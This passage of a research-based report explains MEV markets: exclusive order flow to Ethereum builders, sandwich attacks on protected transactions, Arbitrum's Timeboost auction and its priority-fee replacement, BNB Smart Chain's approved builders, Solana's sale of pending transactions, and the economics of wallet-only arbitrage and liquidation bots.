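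These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' figure of 70.5%, which measures whether a supplier favours a builder, not whether it avoids all others. They also fit the evidence on Kayle, which used two main builders but paid one of them much more. A searcher can favour one builder and still send less valuable trades to others.

### Do builders still need exclusive flow?

For about a year, the market shares of Titan and beaverbuild rose and fell with their exclusive payments, but Zhang and colleagues found that this was no longer true after October 2024. They argue that suppliers now favour the leaders because the leaders win so often.

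The leaders may still depend on exclusive flow despite the weaker correlation. Correlation measures whether two things change together, so a builder that receives roughly the same exclusive payments every day could have a low correlation and still lose most of its auctions if those payments stopped.

Three builders below the top two, rsync, Flashbots and builder0x69, lost market share throughout the study, and their exclusive payments fell too. In half of Flashbots' blocks, exclusive payments were 10 to 100 times its profit, so it could not have afforded its winning bids without them.

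One good supplier can be enough to keep a small builder in business. An atomic arbitrage contract, 0x6980, paid builders 5,715 ETH, and 97.4% of it went to a builder called "I can haz block?". In Yang and colleagues' data for 2024, the two had an exclusive arrangement in only 516 blocks, but the builder's income in those blocks exceeded its bids by an average of 4.8 ETH, nearly ten times the average for Banana Gun and Titan.

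"I can haz block?" still didn't become a major builder. It seems to win mainly when its supplier finds a large trade, which doesn't attract suppliers who need a place in every block. The searcher may also own the builder, since it's impossible to tell from on-chain payments alone whether the two are trusted partners or companies with the same owner.

A builder earns nothing from exclusive transactions unless it wins the block auction. In Pahari and Canidio's sample, another small builder, "Ty for the Block", received 304 exclusive transactions, none of which reached the chain. All came from senders that gave exclusive transactions to no other builder.

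### When a user's trade waits

A searcher can decide for itself whether exclusivity is worth the risk of delay, but a wallet user may never learn that the wallet or its private channel has made that choice. Pahari and Canidio found 12 user swaps that first appeared in only one builder's blocks, stayed there for two or three auctions and then appeared in the public mempool. At least one seems to have been hit by a sandwich attack.

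They suspect that a private channel offered the swaps to one builder and fell back on the public mempool when that builder failed to win. At the time, four of the five major private channels said they shared transactions with several builders. The fifth, MetaMask's, did not disclose its policy.

Some delays are much shorter. Transactions that one searcher sent through Flashbots' private channel appeared in Flashbots' own blocks about 2.6 seconds before they appeared in Titan's. Pahari and Canidio think Flashbots may have released them once its own block was unlikely to win.

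### Attacks on protected transactions

Keeping a transaction out of the public mempool does not always protect it from attackers. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach and colleagues searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks between July 2023 and June 2026 on transactions that should have had some protection. They looked for bots that traded in a pool and reversed the trade within a few blocks, with someone else's swap in between. To exclude ordinary traders, they kept only bots that did this at least 100 times, mostly at a profit.

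| Blockchain | Attacks | Likely source of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | Some validators at first, trading apps from 2025 |
| Tron | 38,567 | A public mempool, where fast bots overtake their victims |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | Order-flow auctions |
| Base | 1,889 | A software bug, and traders with predictable habits |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | None found |

On Ethereum, the attacks earned about $622,000 before fees and $255,000 after them, much less than CEX-DEX arbitrage earns. The attackers seem to have worked with incomplete information. In public sandwiches, the attacker's trades usually sit right beside the victim's. In these attacks, the median was 58 transactions between the first trade and the victim's, and another 131 before the closing trade. A builder attacking its own customers could have placed its trades much closer.

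Heimbach and colleagues also tested the builders by comparing each one's share of attacks with its share of blocks. Titan's share of attacks was 13% to 24% higher than its block share between November 2025 and April 2026, and no builder stood out clearly. This makes it unlikely that one builder was running the attacks in its own blocks. The comparison is weaker evidence against a leak, because an attacker who learned of a transaction from one builder could send the attack to all of them.

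The researchers also found evidence one step earlier, in the order-flow auctions. Of the 39,461 swaps targeted in successful or failed attacks, 63% appeared in the records of at least one auction. Blink's records contained 62% of these, and a third of them appeared only there. Because Blink hides nothing from its approved searchers, its protection depends on which searchers it approves and how they behave.

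Sending a transaction to two auctions can also expose it, even if either auction alone would have concealed it. MEV-Share publishes a scrambled version of each transaction's identifier, while MEVBlocker publishes unscrambled identifiers, mixed with those of decoy transactions. A searcher who reads both feeds can scramble each MEVBlocker identifier in the same way and look for a match in MEV-Share. A match shows that the transaction is real, not a decoy, and the two feeds may reveal different details about it. Of the victims found in auction records, 28% appeared in both feeds.

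A transaction's appearance in an auction's records doesn't prove that the attacker got it there. The other 37% of victims had no match, and the Blink data begin only in August 2025. Some swaps may also have been caught in an attack aimed at someone else. One of the researchers works at Flashbots, which runs MEV-Share.

Discarded blocks exposed another 2,875 private transactions on Ethereum. A validator occasionally publishes a block too late and the network drops it, but anyone can already read its contents. Bots attacked these transactions when they reappeared in a later block.

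Many victims were unlikely to get a rebate from an auction anyway. For 62% of those whose attack began in the same block, Heimbach and colleagues could rule out any profitable back-run among the pools they covered. They suggest that auctions withhold such transactions, for example when a token has no second pool with enough money to trade against.

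## Access rules on Arbitrum, BNB Smart Chain and Solana

A searcher on Ethereum can send a trade to many builders and try another if one rejects it. Searchers have fewer routes on Arbitrum, BNB Smart Chain and Solana. On Arbitrum, one operator orders every transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, two approved builders make most of the blocks. On Solana, a trade goes straight to the validator whose turn it is to produce a block. Anyone with a wallet can send a transaction on all three networks, but the requirements for getting it executed ahead of a rival's differ from one network to the next.

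### Arbitrum: priority by the minute

Arbitrum One is a rollup, a network that processes transactions itself and posts the results to Ethereum. A single system, the sequencer, orders transactions and produces a block about every 250 milliseconds. It keeps pending transactions private, which helps explain why Heimbach and colleagues found no sandwich attacks on Arbitrum.

Arbitrum's sequencer used to process transactions in the order they arrived, so searchers competed on speed. From 17 April 2025, a system called Timeboost let them buy a head start. The sequencer delayed ordinary transactions by 200 milliseconds, but the winner of an auction could use an "express lane" for one minute to avoid the delay. The original proposal, which Goverland reproduces, called the auction "permissionless" and open to everyone.

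Bidders deposited at least the reserve price, usually 0.001 ETH, and had 45 seconds to submit sealed bids for the next minute. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid.

Suppose the price of ETH jumps on Binance, and a trade takes 20 milliseconds to reach the sequencer. Even if an ordinary searcher reacts instantly, the sequencer holds its trade until 220 milliseconds after the jump. The auction winner's trades aren't held, so it can watch Binance for almost 200 milliseconds after the jump and still trade first. If the price falls back in that time, the winner can skip the trade. This is especially useful in CEX-DEX arbitrage, because the exchange price keeps moving.

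### Why two firms won most of the auctions

The first version of *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) found that Wintermute and another trading firm, Selini Capital, had won more than 90% of the auctions. In an updated version, which covers 494,608 auctions up to 13 April 2026, the two firms' share fell to 77% because a reseller called Kairos had won almost all the others. The three together won 99.74%.

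The table compares what the four main winners paid for the express lane with the estimated profits from arbitrage trades sent through it. Kairos's row shows its customers' profits.

| Winner | Paid for the lane | CEX-DEX profit | Atomic arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | 1,079 ETH | 2,267 ETH | 0 |
| Selini | 1,009 ETH | 2,532 ETH | 116 ETH |
| Kairos | 301 ETH | 648 ETH | 18 ETH |
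| JetBuilder | 2.9 ETH | 0.04 ETH | 0.9 ETH |

Selini won about 226,000 rounds, so its profit from atomic arbitrage averaged 0.0005 ETH per round, about half the usual reserve price. It would have lost money on atomic arbitrage alone even if nobody had bid against it. Its CEX-DEX profit averaged 0.011 ETH per round, and it paid 0.0045 ETH per round for the lane.

These figures probably overstate the lane's value, because both firms would have made some of the same trades without it. They also leave out some exchanges and kinds of trade. Even so, the gap between the two strategies is very wide.

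The one-minute rounds added to small searchers' disadvantage. Suppose a searcher finds a $20 arbitrage between two Arbitrum pools about once an hour. It can't predict which minute the arbitrage will appear in, so it values each round in the lane at only about 33 cents. Winners typically paid $10 to $30 per round. A CEX-DEX firm can expect some profit whenever the exchange price moves, so it can outbid this searcher in every round.

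Capital mattered too, because a minute in the lane was worth more to a bidder who could finance and hedge more trades. In the forum discussion of Timeboost's replacement, a trader who said Timeboost had driven them off Arbitrum called competing with Wintermute "impossible", because Wintermute could put a huge amount of money through the lane in a minute, while the trader could afford far fewer trades.

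Messias and Torres counted an average of 2.4 bids per round and only 40 bidding addresses in the whole year. The winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks in their rounds.

Searchers without an exchange account didn't need to win the auction to trade on Arbitrum, because they could still use the ordinary lane. After Timeboost's launch, 89% of atomic arbitrage trades went through that lane, earning $1.67 on average, compared with $0.91 for those in the express lane. These averages don't show that the delay was harmless, because the trades in the two lanes may have differed in other ways.

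### Failed trades in the fast lane

Timeboost's designers hoped it would reduce spam as well as races for speed. In the 2025 version of the study, 22% of express-lane transactions reverted, meaning they failed without moving the trader's tokens. The share rose to 30% in the data to April 2026, compared with about 12% for ordinary transactions.

Part of the increase came from Kairos, whose transactions failed 41% of the time. In one block it submitted six transactions from different senders to the same contract. The first two succeeded and the other four failed. When Messias and Torres replayed each one alone at the top of the block, all six succeeded. They infer that Kairos had checked each transaction separately without considering whether the six conflicted.

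Wintermute's own transactions failed 32% of the time, so resale isn't the whole explanation. Messias and Torres treat the failures as wasted block space, but a searcher might accept them if a failed attempt costs little compared with the profit from a successful one. Paying for the fastest route gets a trade to the sequencer earlier, but the price may already have moved, or another transaction in the same lane may have taken the opportunity.

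### Kairos changes the terms

Kairos belongs to Gattaca, the company behind the Ethereum builder Titan. Kairos bid for whole minutes of the express lane and then sold access one transaction at a time. According to Arbitrum's *how to use timeboost*, the sequencer's software did not initially recognise transfers of the lane to another party, but the winner could submit transactions that other people had signed, which made resale possible.

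In its standard service, Kairos ran a small auction about every 100 milliseconds. A searcher attached a payment of at least 1 wei, the smallest unit of ETH, to its transaction. The searcher with one $20 trade an hour could now bid for that trade alone. But Kairos collected only 11.96 ETH from these on-chain payments, while it paid Arbitrum 301 ETH for the lane.

Kairos became important only after it added dedicated lanes for CEX-DEX arbitrage, with their own computers and network connections. On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini began using Kairos and cut back their own bidding. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* (Öz, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) reports that Arbitrum collected an average of about 63% of the winning bid in the weeks before this change and about 15% in the weeks after.

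The drop follows from the second-price rule. If Wintermute bids $30 and Selini bids $19, Wintermute pays $19. If both firms buy from Kairos and enter only low bids, Kairos can bid $30 and pay $4.50.

Öz and colleagues found little sign that resale raised total profits, which it could have done by giving each moment in the lane to whoever valued it most. Searchers' combined surplus stayed about the same, and Arbitrum received a smaller part of it. They conclude that resale mainly weakened competition. This doesn't prove that the firms agreed to bid less, since each may have independently found it cheaper to pay Kairos per trade. Mamageishvili works at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum and proposed Timeboost's replacement.

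Arbitrum raised the reserve price to 0.0075 ETH on 18 February and put it back to 0.001 ETH a week later. Offchain Labs' *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026) then introduced a reserve price that changed every minute, starting on 27 April.

Kairos offered small searchers an affordable service in place of an auction that was too expensive for them, but its largest customers paid for the CEX-DEX lanes off-chain, which implies some kind of account or agreement with the company. The terms are private, but this arrangement is closer to negotiated access than the public auction was.

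### The vote to replace Timeboost

In *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), Offchain Labs proposed replacing the auction. It argued that few firms were willing to build special bidding tools and forecast profits a minute ahead. It also wanted to attract a new type of exchange whose operators update their quotes on-chain and need frequent, cheap priority to do so.

In the discussion below the proposal, Entropy, which had advised on the policy, said the Timeboost auction captured only 1.74% of the revenue from atomic arbitrage on Arbitrum, while MEV-Boost captured 28.83% on Ethereum. It estimated that Timeboost's annual revenue had fallen to about $2 million after the move to Kairos.

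Arbitrum One has used priority-fee bidding since 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026). The express lane and the 200-millisecond delay are gone. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) reports that the DAO, the token holders who govern Arbitrum, voted for the change that month.

Arbitrum's *The Sequencer and censorship resistance* describes how the new system works. The sequencer collects transactions for 125 milliseconds, then executes them in order of the priority fee they offer per unit of gas. If two offers are equal, the earlier arrival goes first. Anything that doesn't fit waits for the next round, and its place in the queue improves by

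p / (2K),

where p is the priority of the last transaction to get in and K is the number of rounds per block, currently two. If p stays at 4 gwei (billionths of an ETH), a transaction that offers nothing gains 1 gwei of priority each round. After four rounds, or half a second, it ranks level with the last transaction to get in and wins the tie because it arrived earlier. The sender still pays no priority fee.

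A searcher can now bid for a single trade, such as a $20 arbitrage, by filling in a standard field in its transaction, without making a deposit or dealing with a reseller. This should help atomic arbitrage most, because in CEX-DEX arbitrage the firms with exchange accounts and low trading fees keep their advantage. The data on auction winners end five months before the switch, so they don't show whether the mix of winners has changed.

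Speed still matters too. On Base, which also orders trades by fee, Anchuri and colleagues estimate that higher bidders lost at most 1.9% to 2.7% of contested opportunities, by value, because they arrived late. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* says that K can go as high as ten for the first two years, which would shorten a round to 25 milliseconds. A searcher with a slow connection would then miss more rounds, however much it was willing to pay.

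### A data feed that any wallet can buy

The DAO approved a second product, the Fast Feed, in the same vote. It sends subscribers each transaction as soon as the sequencer has ordered and executed it, before the block closes. A subscriber who sees a large swap in a block's first round can try to back-run it in the second, while others are still waiting for the block. The subscriber cannot trade ahead of the swap because the order is already fixed.

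Under the terms in *[Constitutional] AIP Fast Feed*, a buyer pays a smart contract in a dollar-backed token and registers a scrambled copy of its access key. The contract doesn't require the buyer to identify itself. A 24-hour ticket costs at least $17, so 30 days of access costs about $510 at the minimum price.

One forum member asked what would stop a rich trader from buying every ticket. The contract sells at most 200 a day and aims for 100, and the price rises when it sells more than that. After a day on which all 200 sell, the next day's price is

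e^((200 − 100)/144) ≈ 2

times as high. A price that began at $17 would reach about $2,200 after seven sold-out days, and all 200 tickets would then cost about $440,000 a day. Existing subscribers also get the first half of each sales period to renew. That protects them from being bought out, but it could also leave a newcomer waiting when demand is high. These were the proposed starting values, and Offchain Labs can adjust them.

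### BNB Smart Chain: approved builders

BNB Smart Chain also separates building a block from proposing it, but its builders must be on an approved list. It has only 40 to 45 active validators, who take turns proposing blocks. *MEV in Binance Builder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted nine builder brands running about 35 builders between them.

Builders send their bids directly to the validator, without a relay. The validator picks the highest bid and signs a receipt. The winning builder then hands over the full list of transactions, and the validator executes them before signing the block. The validator can therefore read the trades before the block is final, which an Ethereum relay is meant to prevent. Builders rely on the signed receipt and the validator's reputation for protection. There are so few validators that a builder can realistically maintain a connection to each.

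From April 2025 to February 2026, the builders 48Club and Blockrazor made 46.6% and 41.3% of BNB Smart Chain blocks. A validator could build its own block if it received no valid bid, but that happened less than 0.02% of the time. A searcher who wants a good position in a block therefore has to go through a builder, usually one of those two.

Searchers have very little time to react. Wang and colleagues give the interval between blocks as three seconds, but their own counts imply a much shorter one. If 48Club's 18.0 million blocks were 46.6% of the total, the chain produced about 38.6 million in 334 days, or one every 0.75 seconds. The shorter interval strengthens their argument that slow searchers have little chance to react. Transactions from the public mempool also often reached validators dozens of milliseconds after those from builders.

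### Did the builders replace the searchers?

Before late May 2025, independent searchers carried out most of the arbitrage that Wang and colleagues observed, and builders took a share for including it. From then on, Wang and colleagues found large numbers of arbitrage trades by contracts linked to the builders. A typical trade went from USDT to BNB, then to another dollar token and back to USDT in one transaction.

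They attribute 9.63 million such trades to the two builders. 48Club kept about $1.68 million in net profit and Blockrazor about $0.55 million. The average across both was 23 cents per trade. Blockrazor sometimes traded more often than 48Club but earned far less, so control over block space did not guarantee high profits.

However, some of the trades may not have been the builders' own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searchers often find an opportunity and submit it through a builder's private auction, and that such a trade can look on-chain like one by the builder. Some of the apparent change in May could therefore be searchers starting to trade through builders' contracts. Searchers would depend on builders either way, but they would still earn something if the trades were theirs.

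Wang and colleagues also say the two builders made more than 90% of all MEV profit. But their profit data cover only trades they had already linked to these builders, so the data cannot show the builders' share of the whole market.

None of this arbitrage required an exchange account. A searcher could have written the same program as the builders but lacked a place on the approved list, which is a form of negotiated access. An outside searcher also has to accept the share of profit a builder offers, and that builder may run a competing bot.

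### Solana: reaching the scheduled validator

Solana has no public mempool. The network assigns each block to a validator in advance, and most transactions go directly to that validator. Blocks come roughly every 400 milliseconds, so a trade that reaches the validator late may miss the opportunity.

Any wallet can submit a transaction, but a busy validator cannot accept all traffic at once. Solana's "stake-weighted quality of service" prioritizes connections from other validators by how much SOL, the network's token, users have staked with them. Transactions that a trader sends through a large validator are therefore more likely to get through when the network is congested. The trader can buy this access without owning the stake. Everstake, which runs one of the larger validators, sells its priority through a business called Blockspace.

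The scheduled validator also sees trades before they execute. If it shares them with a trader, that trader learns what the lack of a public mempool was supposed to keep private.

### What the September 2026 investigation alleged

Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs published an investigation into the sale of pending Solana transactions in September 2026. Wise (2026) reports its main findings in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*. Everstake sold a feed of pending transactions for $4,000 a month. Vacariu said that Everstake got the data from other validators, which ran software that copied incoming traffic to Everstake's servers. Vacariu also said that Everstake's salespeople offered these validators payments starting at 10 SOL a month, about $1,000.

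Vacariu traced payments from a revenue-sharing wallet to Prostaking, RockawayX, Staking Facilities and Stake.org. Staking Facilities allegedly received more than 950 SOL between July and mid-September, and Prostaking more than 200. That is several hundred SOL a month for Staking Facilities, so some validators seem to have received well above the advertised minimum.

Everstake replied that it doesn't encourage front-running or sandwich attacks, and that it uses filters "specifically to prevent this type of activity". Its Blockspace business also said that other large Solana companies run their own MEV systems, with different designs.

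The payments are better evidence of a data business than of attacks on users. A wallet's history can show that validators received money, but not which trades a subscriber saw or how the subscriber used them. To show front-running, an investigator would have to match trades in the feed to trades that subscribers placed just ahead of them. However, some Solana validators have probably leaked trades before, judging by the early sandwich attacks that Heimbach and colleagues found on the network.

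Users have little protection if the filters fail. Vacariu argued that a trader cannot tell which validators share their traffic and has no way to opt out. This is more serious than an early view of trades on Arbitrum, because a subscriber to the Solana feed may see a swap in time to trade ahead of it.

Searchers pay a posted price for the feed, so for them it counts as paid access. The validators that supply it negotiate their own terms with Everstake, and validators with more stake have more to sell because they produce blocks more often.

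### Block auctions on Solana

Some Solana validators now let outside builders compete to order their transactions. EconoTimes' *Solana's GBX Launches Mainnet Auctions With Two Competing Builders* (November 2026) described a system called GBX, which holds several auction rounds during a validator's turn. Two builders, Astralane's Bifrost and Gattaca's Titan Builder, take part. Validators add the GBX software to their existing setup and can fall back on Solana's normal transaction ordering if it fails.

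GBX says its validators hold about 5% of all stake and earn 1.2 to 1.3 times the average. The higher earnings may partly reflect which validators joined, since operators who already earned more could have signed up first. At 5% of stake, the auctions cover only about one block in twenty, so a searcher who relied on them alone would miss most opportunities.

Gattaca has had a role on three of the networks covered so far. It runs Ethereum's largest builder, it resold priority on Arbitrum, and it is one of two builders in GBX. A searcher with a good relationship with Gattaca may find it easier to start on a new chain because it doesn't have to approach a different company each time.

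### Where an exchange account matters

The table sorts the main steps on the three networks by the kind of access they require.

| Step | Kind of access | What a searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an ordinary transaction on any of the three | Open | A wallet and the network fee |
| Arbitrum's express lane, until September 2026 | Paid | The winning bid for a minute |
| Priority on Arbitrum now | Paid | A higher fee than rivals offer |
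| Arbitrum's Fast Feed | Paid | A daily ticket |
| Building blocks on BNB Smart Chain | Negotiated | A place on the approved list |
| Early data on Solana | Paid | A monthly subscription |
| Hedging a DEX trade on a centralized exchange | Verified | An account in the name of a person or company |

The factor in the last row largely decided who won on Arbitrum, although it is not a rule of any of these networks. Anyone could enter the Timeboost auction under a pseudonym, but the only trade that could cover the price had to be hedged on an exchange. Firms that had already passed the exchange's identity checks therefore won nearly every round until Kairos took over the bidding, and those firms then became its main customers.

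On BNB Smart Chain, the builders' arbitrage could be done entirely with a wallet and code, but it was hard to get a trade into a block on good terms. An anonymous searcher with a large budget could have found profitable trades there but needed a builder's consent to make them. On Arbitrum, the same searcher could have bought the express lane and struggled to use it profitably.

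## Strategies that need only a wallet and code

A searcher without an exchange account can still use any strategy that takes place entirely on blockchains. The main ones are arbitrage between DEX pools, liquidation of risky loans, trades placed around or after a user's swap, and arbitrage between DEXs on different chains. The contracts involved don't check who is trading. Searchers still have to outbid one another, and a small number of them make most of the profit.

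### Arbitrage between pools

In the first example of a DEX trade, a 100,000 USDC purchase pushed a pool's price from 2,000 to about 2,205 USDC per ETH. If a second pool of the same original size still has a price of 2,000, a searcher can buy 23.8 ETH there for 48,780 USDC and sell it to the first pool for 51,220 USDC. This makes the two prices equal and earns the searcher about 2,440 USDC before fees.

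Both trades fit in one transaction, so a flash loan can supply the 48,780 USDC and the searcher needs only enough ETH for the network fee. The payment to the builder can come out of the profit.

Information is harder to get than capital. If the user's purchase went through a private channel, a searcher outside that channel learns of it only when the block is published. By then a better-informed rival may already have traded immediately after the purchase in the same block.

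### Liquidations

Lending contracts let people borrow one token against a deposit of another. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ETH and borrows 15,000 USDC, and the contract allows liquidation once the debt exceeds 83% of the deposit's value. If ETH falls to 1,800 USDC, the deposit is worth 18,000 USDC and the liquidation threshold is 14,940 USDC, which is less than the debt. Anyone may then repay part of the loan and take some of the ETH at a discount. If the contract pays a 5% bonus, a searcher who repays 7,500 USDC receives ETH worth 7,875 USDC.

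The searcher can fund this with a flash loan too, as long as it sells the ETH in the same transaction. The contract gets the lower price from an oracle, a service that reports market prices to the blockchain, so searchers compete to act first after the oracle's update.

Liquidations are rare but valuable. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) counted them on Ethereum, Base and Optimism, another low-fee network built on Ethereum, from September 2023 to July 2025. They estimate that bots on Base earned 1,326 ETH from 38,461 liquidations and 1,483 ETH from 14.4 million arbitrage trades, after paying for failed attempts. The average liquidation therefore earned more than 300 times as much as the average arbitrage trade. But 688 bots shared those liquidations, an average of only about 56 each in 23 months.

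### Trades around or after a user's swap

The pool arbitrage above is a back-run. A flash loan can't fund a sandwich attack, because the victim's swap comes between the searcher's two trades, so those trades can't share one transaction. The searcher in the earlier sandwich example would have needed 100,000 USDC of its own. Order-flow auctions also forbid sandwiching the swaps they handle.

Mancino and Sevim describe a less harmful variant, just-in-time liquidity. The searcher deposits tokens in a pool just before a large swap, earns part of the swap's fee and withdraws the tokens right after. This also requires the searcher's own capital, usually in both of the pool's tokens.

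All of these trades except a back-run in a later block require the searcher to know about the swap before it is final. Most DEX trades are now private, so searchers often depend on feeds such as MEV-Share, which is open, or Blink, which is not. A searcher with only a wallet and code may therefore miss some back-runs that it could execute.

### Open bundle submission

Most Ethereum builders accept bundles through public interfaces, but each builder sets its own terms and can change them without a vote. Ethereum's protocol does not require a builder to accept bundles from unregistered senders, treat all senders equally or keep accepting a particular sender's bundles. If Titan, which builds about half of all blocks, required registration, anonymous searchers would lose access to those blocks even if every other builder stayed open.

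Bots can still fall back on the public mempool, but few arbitrage or liquidation bots succeed there. In Pahari and colleagues' data, only 20,724 of about 1.7 million successful arbitrages and liquidations on Ethereum had gone through the public mempool. The same bots broadcast 24.2 million transactions publicly, and 17.2% of these reached the chain.

### Who wins on Ethereum

Sarenche and Liu tested their model of searcher competition on 577,264 Ethereum arbitrage transactions from 2023. The 855 contracts that carried out these trades took in $37.79 million and kept $8.88 million. The other $28.91 million, or 77%, went to fees and bids.

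They sorted the contracts by strategy. Contracts in the top 10% by number of trades count as high-volume, and those in the top 10% by average profit count as high-margin, with a few adjustments for contracts that met both criteria.

| Type of contract | Contracts | Trades | Revenue | Profit | Share of revenue kept | Average profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-margin | 74 | 3,323 | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | 76% | $375 |
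| High-volume | 88 | 510,620 | $28.8 million | $6.5 million | 23% | $13 |
| Other | 693 | 63,321 | $7.3 million | $1.1 million | 15% | $17 |

Eleven of the high-volume contracts made about 45% of all the profit. Among the contracts in the last row, 616 had a median profit of two cents per trade.

Sarenche and Liu selected the high-margin group for its high profits, so the margins don't show how many others tried the same approach and failed. The group is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer can do well by looking for unusual trades that others miss, although they suggest that these contracts face less competition. The data also leave out every losing bid, and one searcher may own several contracts, in which case profits are even more concentrated than they appear.

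Competition in an open auction can leave searchers with little profit. If only one searcher finds the 2,440 USDC arbitrage, it can offer the builder a small payment. If several find it, they raise their offers, and a winner that pays 90% keeps 244 USDC. A searcher whose contract uses less gas or finds a slightly better route can bid more than the others and still make money.

This effect appeared soon after Flashbots introduced private bidding, which it hoped would spread the benefits of MEV more widely. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) found that searchers averaged a profit of 0.02 ETH per sandwich through Flashbots, compared with 0.13 ETH without it. Miners, who ordered the transactions in blocks at the time, made more with Flashbots.

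Relationships also matter in this supposedly open market. For example, the arbitrage contract 0x6980 sent almost all its payments to a single builder. An outsider with the same code might find the same trades but might not get the same treatment from the builder.

### Speculative arbitrage on layer-2 chains

Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are rollups, also called layer-2 chains. Searchers there don't deal with competing builders and have no public mempool to read. Fees are so low that many bots send transactions that check for a profitable price gap while they execute and trade if there is one. Otherwise, the transaction ends and the bot loses only the fee.

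In the first quarter of 2025, contracts that arbitrage between pools used about 51% of all gas on Base, 55% on Optimism and 7% on Arbitrum, according to *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*. On Base and Optimism, they paid less than a quarter of the fees. On Base, only 6.3% of their transactions that interacted with a DEX made a trade, compared with 12% on Optimism, 52.6% on Arbitrum and 95.8% on Ethereum, where builders drop most bundles that would fail.

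*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) explains the volume of failed attempts with a model of open entry. Suppose the arbitrage opportunities on a chain are worth $100 an hour, each attempt costs one cent, and every attempt has the same chance of success. Because anyone may enter, bots keep adding attempts until they reach 10,000 an hour, at which point they spend $100 to win $100 and their expected profit is zero.

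All bots are equally good in the model, but Wang, Saraf and colleagues note that a bot with better infrastructure or strategy could still make money. Raising the fee to two cents would halve the number of attempts in the example. On Base, speculative bots' gas use fell 28% between October 2025 and February 2026, while the network raised its minimum fee several times. Other changes in the market may have contributed.

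Bots also differ in how much they work out before sending a transaction. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) examines 21.4 million arbitrage trades on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, and 986 million failed attempts by the same bots. It classifies 4,365 bots each week by what their successful transactions read before trading.

| How the bot searches | Bots | Successful trades | Failed attempts | Average success rate per bot | Average cost per success |
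|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a route before sending | 1,634 | 7.7 million | 23.6 million | 42.5% | 0.000095 ETH |
| Checks only the pools it then trades in | 798 | 8.8 million | 27.6 million | 18.5% | 0.000045 ETH |
| Scans many pools during execution | 2,049 | 4.9 million | 934.3 million | 4.6% | 0.000253 ETH |

Some bots changed methods, so they appear in more than one row. At $3,000 per ETH, the costs per success are about 29, 14 and 76 cents. The 4.6% average overstates how often the scanning bots succeed, because it gives a bot with few attempts as much weight as one with millions. Across all their attempts, these bots succeeded about once in 190 tries.

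Wu and Öz's figures cover costs but not profits, so a scanning bot could still make a profit by finding larger trades. Pahari and colleagues tested this by subtracting the fees for failed attempts from each bot's earnings. This reduced the share of profitable arbitrage and liquidation bots from 82% to 28% on Base and from 60% to 24% on Optimism.

Their definition of a speculative bot differs from Wu and Öz's. They check whether the data sent with a successful trade contain a token amount from that trade, which suggests that the bot calculated it in advance. Bots that never sent such an amount count as speculative. As a group, speculative arbitrage bots lost 28 ETH on Base and 31 ETH on Optimism. The other arbitrage bots on Base made 1,511 ETH, so calculating at least some trades in advance appears to be profitable. A bot that encrypts its data could be misclassified.

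Writing such bots may also become easier. *EVAGE* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that writes MEV bots without human help and adapts them to other protocols and chains, and tests it on more than 1.5 million historical blocks from three blockchains. Such a test can show that a bot recognises opportunities, but not how it would perform against live rivals who respond to its bids. The free-entry model suggests that if many people used such a system, the extra competition would absorb much of the gain.

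### What happened when Base sped up its auction

In July 2025, Base shortened its block interval, replacing one priority-fee auction every two seconds with ten shorter ones. Anchuri and colleagues used this change to measure how bids respond when searchers get more frequent chances to trade.

They compared June with August 2025 for 3,032 searcher addresses and 8,053 similarly active addresses that did not compete for priority. To count as a searcher, an address had to send at least 405 transactions, fail at least 20% of the time and have made at least one unusually high bid. They estimated the effect as

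(change in searchers' fees) − (change in the other addresses' fees).

This removes any change that affected both groups by the same amount, such as a general fall in demand. The regression also adjusts for fixed differences between addresses. Searchers' priority fees fell by an estimated 0.187 gwei per unit of gas, or 59% of what they had paid before. For a transaction that uses 400,000 gas, this saves about 22 cents at $3,000 per ETH.

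The direction of this result is more convincing than its exact size. The comparison addresses already paid almost nothing, so their fees had little room to fall. If market conditions had halved everyone's fees, searchers' fees would have fallen a lot and the comparison group's hardly at all. Searchers selected for high bids may also bid less later for ordinary reasons. Selecting addresses using only June's data reduced the estimated fall to 0.120 gwei, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Still, bids were also lower in Jia and Yu's data from Base.

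Speed seems to have decided few of the contests that Anchuri and colleagues could observe. The higher bidder lost because it arrived late in at most 5.4% to 6.6% of contested captures, and in an even smaller share by value. These are upper limits because some of the higher bids probably failed for other reasons, such as a price that had already moved.

About 80% of opportunities attracted only one searcher from the study's group within a two-second block. An outsider could not necessarily have taken these opportunities easily. The count omits searchers outside the group and anyone too slow or badly informed to send a transaction, so a firm can have a large speed advantage without ever appearing in a close race.

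The shorter rounds also changed who took part. In Wu and Öz's data, active arbitrage bots fell from 983 in the four weeks before the change to 462 in the four weeks after. Bots that scanned many pools fell from 63% of the total to 25%. Their transactions use more gas, so they fit less easily into the small first slice of each block. But many of these bots had already left during June, so the new auctions can't explain the whole decline.

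### Arbitrage between chains

The same token can have different prices on two blockchains. A searcher with a wallet on each chain can buy the token in a pool on the chain where it is cheaper and sell it in a pool on the other, without using a centralized exchange. No single transaction can cover both trades, so flash loans can't fund the whole strategy, and one trade may fail after the other has succeeded.

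*Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (Öz, Mazorra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to arbitrage between blockchains. A searcher can keep tokens on both chains and trade on each almost at once. It can also buy tokens on one chain, send them through a bridge (a service that moves value between blockchains), and sell them when they arrive.

In their model, the most profitable trade before fees earns

R(√p − 1)²,

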